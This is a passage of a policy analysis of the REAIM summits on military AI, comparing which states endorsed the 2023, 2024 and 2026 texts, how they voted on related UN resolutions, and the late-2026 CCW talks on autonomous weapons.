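The states on the Dutch list could later endorse two fuller texts, one from Seoul in 2024 and one from A Coruña in 2026. The United States endorsed only the Seoul text, and China endorsed neither.

| Summit | Text | States attending | Endorsers | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
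| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

### Seoul and the Blueprint for Action

South Korea held the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The figure of 96 countries comes from Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article, and the total of 61 endorsers from *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

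The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 points and, unlike the Call, mentions weapons. The endorsers say that AI-enabled weapons and software that supports combat decisions "deserve particular policy attention". They acknowledge that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that personnel should be able to understand and trace what a system produces. They also say human involvement should include measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", which is closer to what treaty campaigners wanted than anything in the Call. They encourage legal reviews and want to keep AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction.

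In the boldest addition, the endorsers call it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. US officials had dropped a nearly identical guideline from the Political Declaration a year earlier.

The Blueprint is no more binding than the Call. Its endorsers "commit" three times, each time to further discussion or cooperation. They also stress that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and innovation. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, called the text a step forward that would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute defended the slow pace, telling Reuters that going "too fast, too soon" could drive many countries away, DW reported.

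About 30 governments that sent representatives did not back the Blueprint, including China, although its delegation had joined the ministerial meeting. China does not seem to have given a reason publicly, and the press reports from Seoul do not include one.

Beijing may have disliked several parts of the text. The endorsers acknowledge the US-led Political Declaration by name, alongside UN processes. They also want "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors". China had just complained about man-made barriers in technology and could have read this as a defence of export controls. The sentence on nuclear weapons is a less likely reason, because in November 2024, two months after the summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. If China did object to that sentence, it probably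 objected to making the commitment at REAIM rather than to the commitment itself.

South Korea's foreign ministry gave the total of 61 but does not seem to have published the names. The Korea Herald names nine endorsers. Seven of them (Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States) had also endorsed the 2023 Call, but Pakistan and Ukraine had not. DW also names Germany, which had endorsed the Call. China dropped out, so at most 56 of the 57 endorsers from 2023 returned, and at least five of the 61 were new. How many others left, and who replaced them, is unknown.

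### A Coruña and Pathways to Action

The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). It took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February.

REAIM's Pathways to Action is mostly a list of practices for defence ministries. It invites states to assess a system's risks before deploying it, test it against defined uses, keep audit trails, have a way of reporting incidents, and train operators before the system enters service. It also recommends appointing an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Its suggestions for cooperation between states include sharing national policies, visiting each other's facilities and arranging crisis communications. The endorsers say that software that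 proposes targets should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

These practices remain voluntary, and phrases such as "where appropriate" and "consistent with national security" soften many of them. The text is weaker than the Blueprint in one respect, because it drops the sentence on nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds that Pathways reflects only two of the five core recommendations of the Global Commission that the Dutch government had set up. The other three are a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS considers the nuclear omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their weapons. But the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all accepted the Blueprint's milder wording on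 nuclear weapons 17 months earlier.

Thirty-five states had endorsed Pathways when the summit closed. The count reached 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS, and Spain's Foreign Ministry listed 45 in July. No later count seems to be available.

### The 2023 and 2026 lists compared

| Region | On both lists | Only in 2026 | Only in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | Austria, Hungary, Ireland | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia |
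| Rest of Europe | Norway, Switzerland, UK | Albania, Iceland, Ukraine | Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia |
| Turkey and the South Caucasus | Armenia, Georgia, Turkey | None | Azerbaijan |
| North America | Canada | None | US |
| Latin America | Chile, Ecuador | Panama | El Salvador |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Pakistan, Philippines | China, Malaysia, Mongolia |
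| Middle East | None | None | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Yemen |
| Africa | Morocco | Ghana, Kenya, Senegal | Rwanda, Tunisia, Zimbabwe |
| Total | 33 | 12 | 24 |

The fall from 57 to 45 understates the turnover, because more than two-fifths of the states on the Dutch government list are missing from the Spanish one. Every EU or NATO member that was not on the Dutch list (Albania, Austria, Hungary, Iceland and Ireland) endorsed Pathways. Kenya was also new to the list, which is unsurprising because it had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

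The later list is also more European. EU members and other European states, excluding Turkey and the South Caucasus, make up 28 of its 45 endorsers, compared with 31 of 57 in 2023. It includes no Middle Eastern governments. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed Pathways.

A missing name may only mean that a government has not endorsed yet. Ten states added their names in the five months after the summit, and others may follow. Some of the 24 may not have gone to A Coruña. Four of them, El Salvador, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Palestine, were among 42 states that said in a joint statement in Geneva in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, which suggests that these four had not lost interest in rules.

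### Votes at the United Nations

Votes on the Dutch–Korean resolutions are a useful check because the UN records what each state did. The first, resolution 79/239, passed on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) shows that Russia and North Korea voted against it. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, and 27 states did not vote.

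Of the 56 UN members on the Dutch list, 55 voted in favour and Rwanda did not vote. But 104 states that had not endorsed the Call also voted in favour, including Israel, India, Brazil and South Africa. Most governments outside REAIM did not object to a modest text on military AI. Voting in New York is also easier because the delegation is already there, whereas endorsing a summit text takes a separate decision at home.

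A year later, the sponsors lost the support of the United States. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, approved the next resolution by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, on 6 November 2025. The United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The full Assembly then adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 to 5, according to the United Nations.

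| State | Call, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | UN vote, 2024 | UN committee vote, 2025 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Endorsed | Endorsed | For | Against | Not endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Not endorsed | For | Did not oppose | Not endorsed |
| Israel | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | For | Against | Not endorsed |
| India | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | For | For | Not endorsed |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited | Against | Against | Not endorsed |

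The United States was the only endorser of the Call to vote against the 2025 resolution. The other 23 endorsers later missing from the Spanish list did not, which is another reason not to read their absence as hostility.

The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and called an attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty". The resolution asked for little beyond further work and talks, but the statement warned that it risked leading to a global regime with central control over the technology and over American "warfighters". The statement also described the United States as the "gold standard" for using AI, because its military had been the first to adopt a policy on autonomy in weapons and ethical principles for AI.

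In 2025 the General Assembly also passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of those systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had endorsed the Blueprint's nuclear sentence. They may have objected to the resolution's scope, since the Blueprint's sentence covered decisions to use nuclear weapons and the resolution covered the whole command and communications system. Or they may be willing to promise human control voluntarily but not to accept a demand for it. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so the loss of the nuclear sentence in A Coruña was part of a wider retreat.

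*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website, reported in early November that the UN had adopted a third Dutch–Korean resolution. The date suggests that this was a First Committee vote, with the full Assembly vote still to come.

### Why fewer states endorsed in 2026

Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), published soon after the summit, argues that the most notable absences "cannot be decoupled" from the move to more detailed measures, although no government had officially explained its decision on Pathways by then. Endorsing the Call placed almost no burden on a state, while endorsing Pathways invites questions about whether the state keeps audit trails and who its responsible AI officer is.

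This account fits China quite well, since it supported only the vaguest of the three texts. It fits the overall numbers badly, because the Blueprint was also more detailed than the Call but attracted more endorsers. Austria, Pakistan and the Philippines, which all wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, did not endorse the weak 2023 text but endorsed the more demanding 2026 one, so detail may have won some support as well as lost some.

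The American position changed with the government. The United States endorsed the Call and the Blueprint and voted for the first UN resolution under President Biden, then opposed the second resolution and stayed off the Pathways list under President Trump. The level of detail in Pathways does not explain the refusal, because Pathways recommends much the same practices as the declaration the United States itself wrote. The reasons the United States gave at the UN do not fully explain its refusal at A Coruña either, because the same statement welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", and REAIM is outside the UN. Just Security points instead to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which called for rapid adoption, and to a wider hostility to regulation.

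RSIS puts more weight on politics and timing. It argues that the summit lost momentum because of the months of delay, while US relations worsened with China and with Europe, where governments feared that Washington might annex Greenland. Disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies added to the strain.

Many American allies, however, endorsed Pathways even though the United States did not, including 24 of NATO's 32 members, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The reasons Poland and the Baltic states did not endorse it are less clear. They depend heavily on American protection, and the threat from Russia may have made them warier of any text about restraint. All four decided in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but so did Finland, which endorsed Pathways.

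Some observers think that the UN resolutions drew states away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading because the same two governments, the Netherlands and South Korea, lead both efforts. That shows what those two governments intended, but a foreign ministry with few staff could still decide that a UN vote was enough. This could plausibly explain why some smaller states, such as Mongolia and Zimbabwe, voted for the 2024 resolution and then did not endorse Pathways.

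On balance, the politics that RSIS describes explain the American absence better than the wording does, though the wording may well have mattered to China. For most of the other 22 states, delay and low priority are at least as likely as a deliberate refusal. RSIS is still concerned about the low total. It doubts that another outcome document would help, and suggests that any fourth summit focus on putting safeguards into practice. The A Coruña summit closed without naming a next host.

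### November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither government put this in a written statement. China said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Nine months earlier, both governments had declined to endorse a text with a similar principle about human judgement, but the principle was probably not their reason for declining.

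In the same month, the parties to the CCW held their review conference in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues write that in 2025 states were still arguing over whether a definition of autonomous weapons should include the word "lethal", and whether a weapon had to identify targets as well as select and engage them. But in September 2026, before the conference, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates at the conference in a video message to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

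Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban. The parties to the talks instead agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, which may or may not be binding, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", but the agreement goes slightly beyond the expert group's previous task, which was to formulate elements of an instrument.

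The drafters will also have to decide what human control means in law. In the 2025 talks, American diplomats argued that human judgement and control were useful guidance but that existing law does not require them. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is consistent with that position.
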